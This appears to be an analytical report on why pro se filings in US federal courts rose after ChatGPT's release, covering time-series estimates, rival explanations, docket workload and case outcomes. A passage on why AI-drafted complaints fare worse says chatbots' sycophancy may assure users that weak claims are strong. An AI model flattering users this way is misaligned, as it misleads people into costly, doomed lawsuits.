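Prisoners are a poor comparison group. More than 91% of their cases were already pro se, so that share could not rise much. In fiscal 2025 it fell by nearly two points, to 89.6%, probably because lawyers filed many petitions for immigration detainees, whom the official table seems to count as prisoners. That fall by itself widened the difference between prisoners and other litigants.

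The number of cases is a better measure because it has no ceiling. Prisoners brought 50,254 pro se cases in fiscal 2019 and 48,183 in 2025, a fall of 4%, according to U.S. Courts. Other pro se cases rose by 62% over the same period. A change that made it easier for anyone to sue alone, such as a looser court rule, should have raised both numbers. But household debt and consumer protection policy also matter much less to prisoners than to other people, so this comparison can't separate their effects from AI's.

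### A steeper slope but no clear jump

Cohen-Sasson examined the timing with an interrupted time-series analysis. This method fits a straight line to the data before an event, then tests whether the line jumps or changes slope when the event happens. For the quarterly pro se share, the usual equation is

share = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

where t counts the quarters, T is the first full quarter after ChatGPT's release, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The first two terms, a + b·t, describe the old trend. The size of any immediate jump is c, and d is the change in slope.

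The old trend was almost flat, at 0.078 percentage points a year. The estimated jump was 1.09 points, with a p-value of 0.17. If there had been no jump, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 17% of the time. The data therefore don't show a clear jump, though there may have been a small one.

The change in slope is much clearer. After the release, the share rose by an extra 0.73 points each quarter, or nearly three points a year. A change that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Over ten quarters, the steeper slope adds 7.3 points, which brings the total to 8.4 with the 1.09-point jump. This agrees with Cohen-Sasson's estimate that the share ended about eight points above its old trend. Controlling for the pandemic made almost no difference.

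Gradual adoption of AI would produce a slow climb like this one. Few people were using ChatGPT in December 2022, and the more capable GPT-4 came out the following March. People then had to discover that a chatbot could draft a complaint, and those with employment claims had to go through a federal agency before they could sue. A large jump in the first quarter would have been harder to attribute to AI.

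But a steeper slope could also come from anything else that built up over those three years, including consumer debt, delays in immigration cases, or online groups where people share templates for lawsuits. A sudden change, such as a cut in the filing fee, would instead cause a jump on a known date. Cohen-Sasson also chose the date of the break in advance, and growth was fastest well after it, so a break in late 2023 might fit just as well. In Shah and Levy's case-level data, the pro se share rose by less than one percentage point in fiscal 2023, just over two in 2024 and nearly three in 2025.

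Cohen-Sasson also ran a regression that compares cases from the same district and broad area of law. After ChatGPT's release, the odds that a plaintiff had no lawyer were 36% higher. Without those controls, the two overall shares (11.33% and 16.94%) imply a 60% increase in the odds. Part of the rise therefore reflects a change in where people sue and what they sue about. AI could still have caused some of that change, for example by bringing in more civil rights plaintiffs.

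### Household debt and the Great Recession

In Georgetown Law's critique, Tashea's main alternative explanation is economic hardship. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, including $1.28 trillion on credit cards, and more lower-income borrowers were falling behind on payments. People in financial trouble have more legal disputes and less money for lawyers. Tashea thinks this could also explain why the rise was concentrated in areas such as consumer credit and foreclosure, since people with patents or large shareholdings can usually pay for a lawyer. He adds that filings began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

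He is right that fiscal 2021 was the low point. In the case-level data, the pro se share rose from 12.5% that year to 14.1% in 2022. But it had also been 14.1% in 2019, so the growth before ChatGPT only reversed a fall during the pandemic. The number of pro se cases in 2022 was still about 13% below its 2019 level.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that cases with lawyers also rose, by 21% between fiscal 2022 and 2025, but were still 3% below their 2019 level. A general recovery in litigation would explain that increase, but not why pro se cases rose so far above their earlier level.

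The Great Recession could help show how much hardship affects pro se filings, but the sources disagree about what happened. Tashea writes that pro se filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, from 10% of the federal docket to 14%. The Law360 Pulse article reports that they rose nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. But Shah and Levy, citing Gough and Taylor Poppe, describe the pro se rate as "notably unperturbed by the Great Recession."

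None of these descriptions matches the official table. U.S. Courts' *Civil Pro Se And Non-Pro Se Filings, by District*, an earlier version of Table C-13, lists 20,192 non-prisoner pro se cases for fiscal 2008. U.S. Courts counted 26,859 in fiscal 2012, 33% more. Over the period in the Law360 Pulse article, these cases rose 20%, from 20,545 in fiscal 2007 to 24,708 in the 2013 table. With prisoners' cases included, the increase was 10%.

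Tashea's 42% may still be a fair reading of the Integrated Database, Shah and Levy's other source, where pro se shares are generally higher. Using the same court records, Gough and Taylor Poppe found that the pro se rate in non-prisoner cases rose from 9.9% in 2006 to 13.8% in 2012. The recession clearly affected the rate, and Shah and Levy are wrong to suggest otherwise.

The recent rise is much larger, though, as Table C-13 shows:

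| | Fiscal 2008 to 2012 | Fiscal 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro se cases at the start | 20,192 | 22,322 |
| Pro se cases at the end | 26,859 | 41,490 |
| Increase in cases | 33% | 86% |
| Increase in pro se share | 2.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Growth in the first year | 13% | 23% |
| Growth in the last year | 4% | 32% |

During the recession, growth was fastest at the beginning, when U.S. Courts counted 22,821 cases in fiscal 2009, and then slowed. The recent growth was fastest in the latest year. Unemployment was also much lower this time, staying below 5% from 2022 to 2025 after reaching 10% in 2009. If economic hardship were the main cause of the recent rise, much milder hardship would have had more than twice the effect it had during the recession.

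Tashea's account of how debt leads to pro se cases doesn't fit the federal figures well either. He writes that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would produce more defendants without lawyers, but federal cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell by 16%. Debt collectors also sue mostly in state courts.

A better version of the argument is that people in debt sue collectors and credit bureaus. This has some precedent, since federal consumer credit suits tripled from 268 a month in fiscal 2007 to 819 a month in 2011, according to TRAC's *Consumer Credit Civil Lawsuits Starting to Fall* (2012). But lawyers file most of these cases. If about 9% were pro se, as in later years, the surge added only about 600 pro se cases a year. Total pro se cases rose by 5,250 over the same period, reaching 25,795 in fiscal 2011, according to U.S. Courts.

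Fee-waiver figures are also evidence against hardship as the main cause. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of pro se cases with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterward. Based on the average number of pro se filings in each period, cases with waivers rose from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter. Cases without waivers rose from about 2,400 to 4,120, accounting for roughly three-quarters of the total increase.

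But courts waive the filing fee only for people with very little money. Someone with a job and heavy credit card debt may have to pay the $405 and still be unable to afford a lawyer. The falling waiver rate is therefore better evidence against a surge among the poorest plaintiffs than against a surge among people on middle incomes.

### Weaker federal enforcement in 2025

Tashea also argues that when agencies stop enforcing the law, companies behave worse and the people they harm have to go to court themselves. The largest one-year increase in pro se filings came in fiscal 2025, and the Trump administration took office in January of that year. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions and severely cut its program for handling consumer complaints. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70% of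 its lawyers.

He cites a staff attorney at the federal court in Minnesota, who told The New York Times that filings by non-prisoners had risen 50% starting around March 2025. Official counts from U.S. Courts support that account. Minnesota had 324 pro se cases in fiscal 2023, 314 in 2024 and 443 in 2025, a 41% increase from 2024 to 2025.

But pro se filings were rising nationally long before the change of administration. In U.S. Courts data, again excluding the Northern District of Florida, 48% of the increase between fiscal 2022 and 2025 had occurred by September 30, 2024, so the new administration's actions can't explain that part.

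Weaker enforcement could explain some of the other half. Cohen-Sasson found that civil rights filings rose both with and without lawyers, as one would expect if more people had grounds to sue, although that comparison starts in late 2022. But the pro se share also rose in personal injury and contract cases, most of which have nothing to do with either agency.

AI use was also growing quickly in 2025, when the share of complaints flagged by Shah and Levy's detector tripled. Minnesota's sudden increase therefore fits both explanations.

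### Who the additional plaintiffs are

The additional cases could come from people who wouldn't otherwise have sued, people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, or people who already sued without a lawyer and now do so more often.

People who would otherwise have hired a lawyer probably account for less than half of the increase. In the Miami data, filings without a lawyer rose by an average of 2,271 a quarter, while filings with one fell by 1,017. Even if all 1,017 of those cases were instead filed without a lawyer, they would make up only 45% of the increase. The real share is probably lower, because some of the fall in filings with a lawyer began before ChatGPT. It could be higher only if those filings would otherwise have grown.

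Repeat filers don't seem to be the main cause either. Shah and Levy's early analysis of surnames found only a small effect. Cohen-Sasson tested this more directly by checking whether each plaintiff's name had appeared earlier in the study's collection of complaints, which goes back to fiscal 2018. Among freely drafted complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, 79.4% of those with an AI-like style came from first-time filers, compared with 70.2% of the others.

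"First-time" means only that the plaintiff is new to that collection. The plaintiff may have sued before in another area of law, in a state court, or in a case whose complaint nobody uploaded. Two people with the same name can also look like one repeat filer. Flagged complaints tend to be more recent, so their filers' names have more earlier names to match by accident. This likely error should make those filers look less like newcomers, which makes the result stronger.

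The gap doesn't show that these people would have stayed out of court without AI. First-time filers would use AI more often than repeat filers even if it had no effect on who sues, because they have no old complaint to reuse and so need a chatbot more. A better test would be whether first-time filers make up a larger share of all pro se plaintiffs than they did before ChatGPT, but Cohen-Sasson doesn't report that comparison.

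The new plaintiffs may include a slightly higher share of women. Judging by first names, women wrote 19.7% of the flagged complaints and 15.0% of the others, but the difference is only borderline statistically significant. Fee waivers were about equally common in both groups, at 27.3% and 24.4%.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, is one plaintiff who is neither poor nor a former client of a lawyer. According to Law360 Pulse, Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations to sue four universities that had rejected his son, but none would take the cases. He and his son then used AI to draft the complaints and filed them in early 2025. Zhong calls AI a "game changer" for someone with no legal training who speaks English as a second language. Plaintiffs like him add to the number of lawsuits without taking work from lawyers.

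### How much of the rise could AI explain?

The evidence on AI-written text gives a rough idea of how much of the increase AI drafting could explain. Shah and Levy's sample of 1,600 complaints isn't much help because only some of them are pro se, though Tashea mistakenly assumes they all are.

The Miami study's pro se sample is more useful. On average, the additional filings made up 35% of all pro se filings after ChatGPT's release. If AI drafting explained all of these additional filings, at least 35% of pro se complaints would be AI-drafted, and more if people who would have sued anyway also used AI. Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9% of freely drafted complaints were AI-drafted, which would account for at most about two-fifths of the increase.

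That isn't a firm upper limit, because the style score misses some AI-written text and covers only two areas of law. A chatbot can also persuade someone to sue without writing the complaint. AI use may also have been much higher by the end of the period, judging by the rapid growth the Stanford researchers found in Santa Clara County. But as Tashea puts it, "everyone's using AI to write everything", and many of those who used it would have sued without it.

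If AI drove the rise, one might also expect pro se filings to have grown most where AI-like complaints are most common. Cohen-Sasson gives the share of freely drafted complaints that were flagged in seven federal circuits (regional groups of districts). The table compares these shares with the growth in pro se cases in Table C-13, excluding the Northern District of Florida.

| Circuit | Flagged complaints | Growth in pro se cases, fiscal 2023 to 2025 |
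|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 33.3% | 49% |
| Fourth | 30.0% | 64% |
| First | 29.3% | 54% |
| D.C. | 29.1% | 71% |
| Eleventh | 24.7% | 60% |
| Sixth | 15.5% | 74% |
| Ninth | 14.9% | 50% |

Growth shows no sign of a relationship with the flagged share across circuits. It was almost the same in the circuits with the highest and lowest flagged shares, and it was fastest in the Sixth, where the flagged share was the second lowest. This is a weak test because it covers only seven circuits and the flagged share includes some complaints written without AI. Still, if AI caused the rise, growth should have been faster where the flagged share was higher, and the available data don't confirm that.

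AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise. It explains better than debt or federal policy why the increase began when it did, kept accelerating and came almost entirely from plaintiffs. But the evidence doesn't show that AI caused every additional case, and any precise percentage would be a guess.

### Studies that could settle the question

An experiment would give the clearest answer. A legal aid office could offer an AI drafting tool, with some training, to a random half of the people who ask it for help, then search court records to see how many in each half filed a lawsuit. Because the groups would be alike in every other way, debt and politics couldn't explain a difference. But many people in the other half would use a chatbot anyway, so the experiment would measure the effect of better access to AI rather than access itself.

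Researchers could also use records from AI companies. Shah and Levy say that without detailed usage data, they can't use differences in how quickly people adopted AI. With monthly counts of legal questions from each district, researchers could check whether filings rose first where people began asking chatbots about the law. They would have to rule out the reverse explanation, since people who already plan to sue will ask more legal questions. To do that, they could look for places where usage rose for an unrelated reason, such as a phone company giving its customers a free chatbot subscription.

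Surveys would be cheaper. Cohen-Sasson suggests surveying or interviewing litigants and collecting reports from court clerks, mainly to find AI use that leaves no trace in the text. A survey could also ask plaintiffs whether they had tried to hire a lawyer and what they would have done without AI. People can't always answer the second question accurately, but their answers would help separate new plaintiffs from those who gave up on hiring a lawyer.

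Researchers could test Tashea's political explanation with existing court records. The Integrated Database includes the date of each filing, so they could check whether consumer and civil rights suits rose sharply from early 2025, compared with suits in areas of law that the two agencies don't enforce. If weaker enforcement was the cause, suits filed by lawyers should have risen too, and the increase should be smaller in states with their own active consumer protection agencies.

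Shah and Levy are preparing a dataset with fuller names, which should show how many of the additional cases come from people who had sued before. They also plan to track individual lawyers over time. If many people are replacing lawyers with chatbots, lawyers who represent individuals in employment and consumer cases should be losing clients.

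## What happens to the cases after filing

Many lawsuits filed since ChatGPT's release have not ended, so their outcomes are missing from the court data. This problem, called right-censoring, can make recent cases look different from older ones even if they are not.

Shah and Levy use an imaginary court to explain the problem. Half of its cases take six months and the other half take 18. Suppose the data stop on December 31, 2025. All the cases filed in January 2023 have ended by then, so a researcher would correctly calculate an average of 12 months. Among the cases filed in January 2025, only the six-month ones have ended, so their average is six months. The court appears to have become twice as fast because the slow cases are missing from the data.

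Any figure based on finished cases, including win rates, can be biased in the same way. According to Shah and Levy, economists usually avoid this bias by studying cases old enough that all of them have ended, while legal scholars who study recent cases have mostly not corrected for it.

Their own remedy is to observe every case for the same length of time. They chose 180 days and left out cases too recent to have had 180 days by the end of 2025, so April to June 2025 is the last complete quarter. The share of cases that ended by day t is then

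(number of cases with R ≥ W and T ≤ t) / (number of cases with R ≥ W)

where R is the number of days from filing to the end of the data, T is how many days the case lasted, and W is 180. In the imaginary court, half the cases from either year end within six months, so the false speedup disappears.

This method misses anything that happens more than 180 days after filing. In an average quarter before AI, the federal courts received about 6,300 pro se cases, and about 2,000 ended within 180 days. Shah and Levy's results on outcomes therefore describe roughly the fastest third of cases. A 365-day window captures more endings but excludes every case from 2025, when pro se filings rose most.

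### More entries on the docket

Shah and Levy measured activity by counting docket entries in the first 180 days of each case. Pro se cases from the second quarter of 2025, the latest quarter studied, generated 158% more entries per court than those from an average quarter before AI. The increase averaged 64% over the whole period since late 2022.

Courts had more pro se cases, and each case had more entries. The average number of entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, or 38%. An increase of 158% means the total was 2.58 times as large as before, and

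2.58 ≈ 1.38 × 1.87

so the number of pro se cases per court was about 1.87 times as large. More cases alone would have raised the total by 87%, and more entries per case alone would have raised it by 38%. The other 33 points come from the extra entries in the extra cases. Most of the 158% is therefore the rise in filings measured again, and only the 38% is new information about what happens inside a case.

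The total rose from about 1,030 entries per court to about 2,650. The increase is about 25 entries per working day, shared among all the judges and staff of an average court.

| Type of case | Entries per case before AI | Entries per case, April to June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pro se | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Simple pro se | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Complex pro se | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
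| Lawyers on both sides | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

Simple cases, meaning those in areas of law where people often sued without a lawyer before AI, account for nearly nine-tenths of the additional pro se entries. In complex areas, total pro se entries per court rose 82%, almost entirely because there were more cases.

Cases with lawyers also became busier. They had more entries than pro se cases before AI and slightly fewer by 2025. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too. They also raise the possibility, in their conclusion, of an arms race in which lawyers write more because people without lawyers do. But both sides have lawyers in these cases, so nobody is responding to a pro se opponent.

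If something common to all cases pushed up entries by 23%, the part specific to pro se cases is only about 12%. The 12% figure could understate AI's effect on pro se cases, since AI may also have caused some of the rise in lawyers' cases.

Georgetown Law criticizes Shah and Levy for describing people without lawyers as a burden on courts while overlooking the growth in filings by parties with lawyers. The docket figures partly support this objection. The Integrated Database sample for fiscal 2025 has about 177,000 cases with lawyers. At 4.3 more entries per case than before, these cases would add roughly 760,000 entries a year. The total pro se increase, counting both extra cases and extra entries per case, is about 600,000. This estimate is rough because it applies one quarter's averages from 54 districts to the whole country for a year.

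The gap in the late-2024 data, mostly in cases with lawyers, adds some uncertainty. Shah and Levy say the gap was over by the first quarter of 2025, but they also say the sharp rise in activity began in 2025, right after it. If the court data feeds became more complete then, some of the rise could reflect better recording. The figure for complex pro se cases stayed flat, which is evidence against this, since better recording should have added entries there too.

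### What a docket entry costs a judge

The study counted docket entries, so a notice that a defendant has received the complaint counts the same as a 40-page ruling. Shah told Law360 Pulse that the new cases seem "heavier", with more motions and perhaps more pages, but the study did not measure the length of entries.

Court researchers have tried to measure the work directly. For the Federal Judicial Center's *2003–2004 District Court Case-Weighting Study*, Krafka and Lombard (2005) combined the frequency of each type of event in a case with the time judges need for it. The estimates for "other civil rights" cases, the area where half the plaintiffs or more now sue alone, include these:

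| Event | Judge's time |
|---|---|
| Order on summary judgment | 8 hours |
| Order on another substantive motion | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| Order on a discovery dispute | 1 hour |
| Any other order on a motion | 45 minutes |

A substantive order takes nearly ten times as long as a routine one. The list has no separate times for papers the parties file, because those take a judge's time only through the hearings and orders they lead to. The six or so additional entries in an average pro se case could therefore add almost no work for the judge if they are notices and short letters, or more than seven hours if one is a ruling on a motion to dismiss.

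These times are more than 20 years old and are averages for all cases of a type, with or without lawyers. The study also counted the hearings, conferences and trials that district judges conducted, but magistrate judges and court staff do much of the early work on pro se cases. Events are also difficult to count because some courts record a hearing under its own name and others enter only generic "minutes", so the Federal Judicial Center had to infer the type of proceeding from other information.

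GAO, Congress's auditor, doubted the whole approach. In *Federal Judgeships*, it said the design assumed that adding up the time for separate events gives an accurate estimate of the time a judge spends on a case. The previous weights, from 1993, came from judges' own records of their hours, so it was possible to calculate how accurate the weights were.

A raw count of entries is cruder than either method. It shows that more is happening in the average pro se case, but not that judges spend 38% more time on it. Kim reports that many judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, so the time per document may even have fallen. Shah and Levy could better estimate the time judges spend by sorting their 46 million entries into orders, motions and notices.

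### No change in speed

Shah and Levy calculated the share of each month's new pro se cases that ended within 180 days. That share fell during the pandemic but had recovered by the time ChatGPT appeared, and in fiscal 2023 to 2025 it was within the normal range for 2015 to 2019. The results are much the same for windows of 90 and 365 days, and for cases with lawyers.

So far, courts seem to have kept up with the growing number of pro se cases. The share that ends within 180 days has held steady. About 2,000 of the cases filed each quarter before AI ended that quickly, compared with more than 4,000 of those filed in the second quarter of 2025.

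The new cases could differ from the old ones even if the same share end within 180 days. That share would rise if judges dismissed more weak cases early and fall if judges were overloaded, and the two effects could cancel out. Delays may also appear first in cases that take a year or more, and the data end too soon to show how long cases from 2025 will last.

### How the cases end

Shah and Levy sorted the pro se cases that ended within 180 days into four groups:

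| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settled or negotiated | 20% | 23% |
| Clear loss for the person without a lawyer | 19% | 13% |
| Clear win for the person without a lawyer | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The researchers describe this mix as broadly stable. They had expected easier filing to bring in weaker cases but found little sign of it.

Jason Tashea, in Georgetown Law's critique, reads the same figures as a possible improvement because people without lawyers are losing less and settling more. But a plaintiff has usually lost when a judge dismisses the case. Dismissals and clear losses together fell only from 79% to 76%, half the apparent six-point improvement.

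Much of the fall in clear losses may come from a change in who the pro se parties are. The figures include defendants without lawyers, who often lose by default because they never respond to the lawsuit. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 19% of pro se cases before AI to 9% in fiscal 2025. If, hypothetically, half of those cases and 12% of the others ended in a clear loss, this change would lower the overall rate from 19% to about 15% without either group doing better. Shah and Levy do not give separate results for plaintiffs, which would settle the point.

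Settlements are also hard to interpret. The court records don't show the amounts paid, and the category may include cases that plaintiffs withdrew. Plaintiffs may withdraw because they have given up or because they got what they wanted. For example, an immigrant who sued in Vermont over a delayed green card has no reason to continue once the agency decides the application.

The numbers of settlements and dismissals changed much more than their percentages. Pro se cases settled within six months rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and those dismissed rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. As Cohen-Sasson points out, more lawsuits can produce more successes even if the chance of success in each one stays the same.

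Clear wins remain "very, very, very rare", Levy told Law360 Pulse. They account for under 1% of all cases that ended, including settlements. This share is not the chance of eventually winning, partly because few cases reach a trial within six months.

Win rates look higher when researchers count only cases with a clear winner. A University of Chicago study cited by the ABA Journal found that pro se plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017. The pattern is similar in employment suits, where plaintiffs without lawyers lose on the merits more than 40 times for each win and settle far less often than other plaintiffs, according to *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (Olson, 2026), an article on data from the legal analytics company Lex Machina.

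### AI-flagged complaints end earlier

Shah and Levy could not tell which of these cases involved AI. In the Miami study, Cohen-Sasson used the style score to identify complaints that looked AI-written and compared their outcomes with those of other complaints. The main comparison covers cases that have ended and that began with a freely drafted complaint filed after ChatGPT's release. Of these complaints, 406 looked AI-written and 1,911 did not.

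Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson counted dismissals for failing to pursue the case, for lack of jurisdiction and for "other" reasons, but not settlements or voluntary withdrawals. Most of the gap is in the "other" category, so it is hard to tell what was wrong with the complaints.

The flagged cases also ended earlier in the process, with 47.8% ending before the defendant had answered the complaint, compared with 39.0% of the rest. Court screening of fee-waiver cases could account for at most about three of the nine percentage points between them, because fee waivers were only slightly more common in flagged cases.

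Law360 Pulse also reports that plaintiffs won 6.4% of lawsuits filed using AI and 8.4% of the others. These percentages cover only cases with a clear judgment for one side. The group flagged as using AI had only 47 such judgments, so 6.4% is three wins. A fourth win would have made its win rate slightly higher than the other group's. Cohen-Sasson rightly concludes that the data show no effect on wins in either direction.

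The difference in dismissals is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but right-censoring could have produced it. Flagged complaints tend to be more recent because AI use was growing. A case from 2025 is in the sample only if it ended quickly, while a case from early 2023 had more than two years to end. Cases that end quickly are probably dismissed more often, since settlements and judgments tend to take longer.

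Suppose, again with invented figures, that judges dismiss 70% of the cases that end quickly and 40% of those that end slowly, whether or not anyone used AI. If 45% of the unflagged cases in the sample and 70% of the flagged ones ended quickly, the overall dismissal rates would be 53.5% for unflagged cases and 61% for flagged ones. Those rates almost match the real ones, even though AI makes no difference to the judges' decisions in this example.

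Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that the results describe only finished cases and that right-censoring remains a concern. Applying Shah and Levy's 180-day window to the Miami data would show how much of the gap remains when every case is followed for the same length of time. Until someone does that, the higher dismissal rate is a reason to suspect problems with AI-drafted complaints, but not firm evidence of them.

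### Why the two studies can both be right

Shah and Levy compared all pro se cases before and after AI became available and found little change in outcomes. Cohen-Sasson compared only complaints from the later period and found that those with signs of AI do worse than those without. The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

Even if the difference between those two groups is real, it would account for less than half of the three-point rise in the dismissal rate that Shah and Levy found. Flagged complaints make up 17.5% of the finished cases in the main Miami comparison, so if judges dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only 1.3 points.

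The result is also consistent with the additional cases being weaker than the old ones. If these cases, about 35% of recent pro se filings by the Miami counts, caused the whole three-point rise in dismissals, judges must have dismissed them eight or nine percentage points more often than other pro se cases. That would be a substantial difference in quality, despite the small change in the average. But the shift from defendants to plaintiffs could also have raised the dismissal rate.

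### Why AI-written complaints might not do better

AI-flagged complaints cite more law than others but have poor results. Cohen-Sasson calls this a "litigation-efficacy paradox" and suggests three explanations.

One is that AI improves a complaint's writing and legal citations without adding the facts that make a claim plausible. For the warehouse worker in the earlier example, a chatbot can name the right employment statute and cite a dozen cases, but only she knows what happened at work. If she doesn't supply those details, the complaint may read well and still fail.

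This explains why AI might not help, but not why complaints drafted with it would do worse than others. For them to do worse, the AI text would have to replace useful facts or cause new problems. James Tyminski, a defense lawyer, described a possible example to Law360 Pulse. A woman suing one of his firm's clients filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

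Another explanation is that people are filing weaker cases. Writing a complaint used to take so much effort that many people with doubtful claims gave up, an obstacle Cohen-Sasson calls the "friction filter". If a chatbot can produce the complaint in minutes, people have less reason to ask whether the case is worth bringing. A court may then dismiss the case because the claim is weak, even if the AI wrote the complaint as well as the facts allowed.

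However, the effort of drafting was never a very accurate filter, because it also stopped people who had strong claims but little time, education or English. Removing it should bring in good cases as well as bad ones, so the average quality could rise or fall. The rise in settlements suggests that at least some of the new cases have merit, though a defendant may also settle a weak case because fighting it would cost more.

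Chatbots may also encourage people to overestimate their chances. Language models tend to agree with their users, which AI researchers call "sycophancy." Someone who tells a chatbot that an employer broke the law may get a confident legal argument that they are right, whereas a lawyer might have warned that the claim was weak. Cohen-Sasson sees that warning as a second filter that AI removes. But many of these people could not have afforded a lawyer's advice anyway, so AI removed the warning only for those who would otherwise have asked for it.

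Overconfident plaintiffs should also be harder to settle with. Olson cites unrealistic expectations about damages as one reason pro se employment cases settle less often. In Shah and Levy's data, the share of pro se cases that settled rose from 20% to 23%, which suggests that chatbots aren't making this problem much worse, although those figures cover only cases that ended within six months.

A simpler possibility is inexperience. First-time filers accounted for a larger share of the flagged complaints than of the others, and they may make more procedural mistakes with or without AI. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints among first-time filers only would help test this.

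Cohen-Sasson's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper proposes a different method for testing each. Researchers could read judges' dismissal opinions, have experts rate the merit of a sample of complaints, or run experiments in which people without legal training use a chatbot. If the problem is that complaints are polished but lack substance, judges should mostly criticize missing facts. If people are filing weaker cases, the experts should find more claims that better drafting could not have saved.

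## Experiments on whether legal help improves results

Judges may have dismissed more of the AI-flagged complaints in the Miami study because of the AI, or because the people who used it already had weaker cases. Court records can't show which explanation is right because they don't show how the same person would have done without help. A randomized trial can separate the two explanations because chance decides who is offered help.

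No published trial appears to have followed people who used AI in their own lawsuits through to judgment. The closest evidence comes from trials of human legal help, which measured results in real cases, and from AI experiments, which mostly measured document quality or the speed of a task.

### Student lawyers in unemployment appeals

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied people in Massachusetts in disputes over unemployment benefits. Between 2008 and 2010, 207 of them asked for help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run law office that had more callers than it could serve. Seventy-eight randomly chosen callers received an offer of representation by a supervised law student. The other 129 received the phone numbers of other legal aid groups.

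| | Offered a student lawyer | Not offered one |
|---|---|---|
| Won, all claimants | 76% | 72% |
| Days from first interview to decision | 53 | 37 |
| Won, claimants appealing a refusal of benefits | 70% | 65% |

(The figures are weighted averages, because the chance of an offer varied with the time of year.)

The difference in wins, which is closer to five points before rounding, could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the effect of an offer runs from a loss of six points to a gain of 16, or to a gain of nine after adjusting for the claimants' backgrounds. A small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely. An offer lengthened the wait by about 40%, which was statistically significant. For people whose benefits the agency had wrongly refused, that probably meant more time without income.

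The trial measured the effect of offering people a representative. That effect is smaller than the effect of having one if some people decline the offer and others find help elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak could not reach a firm conclusion about whether having a representative changed the chance of winning.

The setting may explain the result. A state employee had already collected the basic facts and documents, and the judge asked the first questions at the hearing, so a claimant without a lawyer had much less to do than a plaintiff in federal court. The warehouse worker has to write a complaint with enough facts in it, answer a motion to dismiss and get through discovery. A lawyer has more chances to make a difference there, and a good chatbot might too.

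The trial is more useful as a warning about comparisons without random assignment. Callers to the Bureau won 70% of the time if they were offered the students' help and 65% of the time if they weren't, a difference of 5 points. Across Massachusetts, claimants who appealed a refusal of benefits won about 47% of the time in 2009, so comparing the callers offered help with claimants statewide would suggest that the students added 23 points. Most of that gap seems to reflect who called the Bureau, although some callers without an offer may have found a lawyer elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak also reviewed dozens of earlier studies of legal representation and considered only two credible, both randomized. Without random assignment, comparing people who use AI with people who don't has the same weakness.

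### Full and limited help in eviction cases

Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy then ran two trials with Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013) describes the trial that is more relevant to chatbots because every tenant in it received help with paperwork. The trial covered 129 cases in a state district court. Tenants first attended a session on how to fill in an answer to the landlord's claim and a request for evidence. Some were then randomly selected to be offered a lawyer for the whole case as well.

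About two-thirds of the tenants with an offer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In cases that were mainly about money, tenants with an offer received payments or rent waivers worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, while the others received an average of 1.9 months' rent.

The same three researchers described the second trial in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012). The trial involved 184 cases in a specialized housing court, according to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*. Tenants who weren't offered full representation were referred to a "lawyer for the day", who helps people at the courthouse on the day of their hearing. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from full representation.

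The two trials suggest that having a lawyer at the hearing may help tenants much more than getting help with forms. In the district court, tenants who were not offered representation had completed their papers but then faced the landlord's side without a lawyer, and they did much worse than those who received an offer. In the housing court, where both groups had access to a lawyer on the day, their results were similar. But the trials also differed in the type of court, the legal aid office and the tenants it accepted, and any of these could explain the different results.

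If that reading is right, it limits what AI drafting can do for people who represent themselves. A chatbot can write the papers and explain the next step, but it can't question a witness or negotiate in the courthouse hallway. But the trials can't show that help with papers is worthless, because neither had a group of tenants who got no help at all. They also involved people defending their homes in state court, while the growth in federal pro se cases came from plaintiffs, and many of those plaintiffs' cases are decided on written filings before any hearing.

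### AI in the hands of trained users

Most controlled trials of AI in legal work have used law students. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two from 2024. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave legal drafting assignments to 59 students. Access to GPT-4 made the students much faster but had little or no effect on the quality of their work. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 students work with legal complaints. When AI highlighted passages, students finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

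Worledge and colleagues ran their own trial on default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant never responds. Debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts and sue to collect them, request thousands of these judgments a year in Los Angeles. Court lawyers there have about four minutes to check each request. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build a tool that checks a case file against seven legal requirements and quotes the passages that support each conclusion. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave each student 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students, chosen at random, had the tool.

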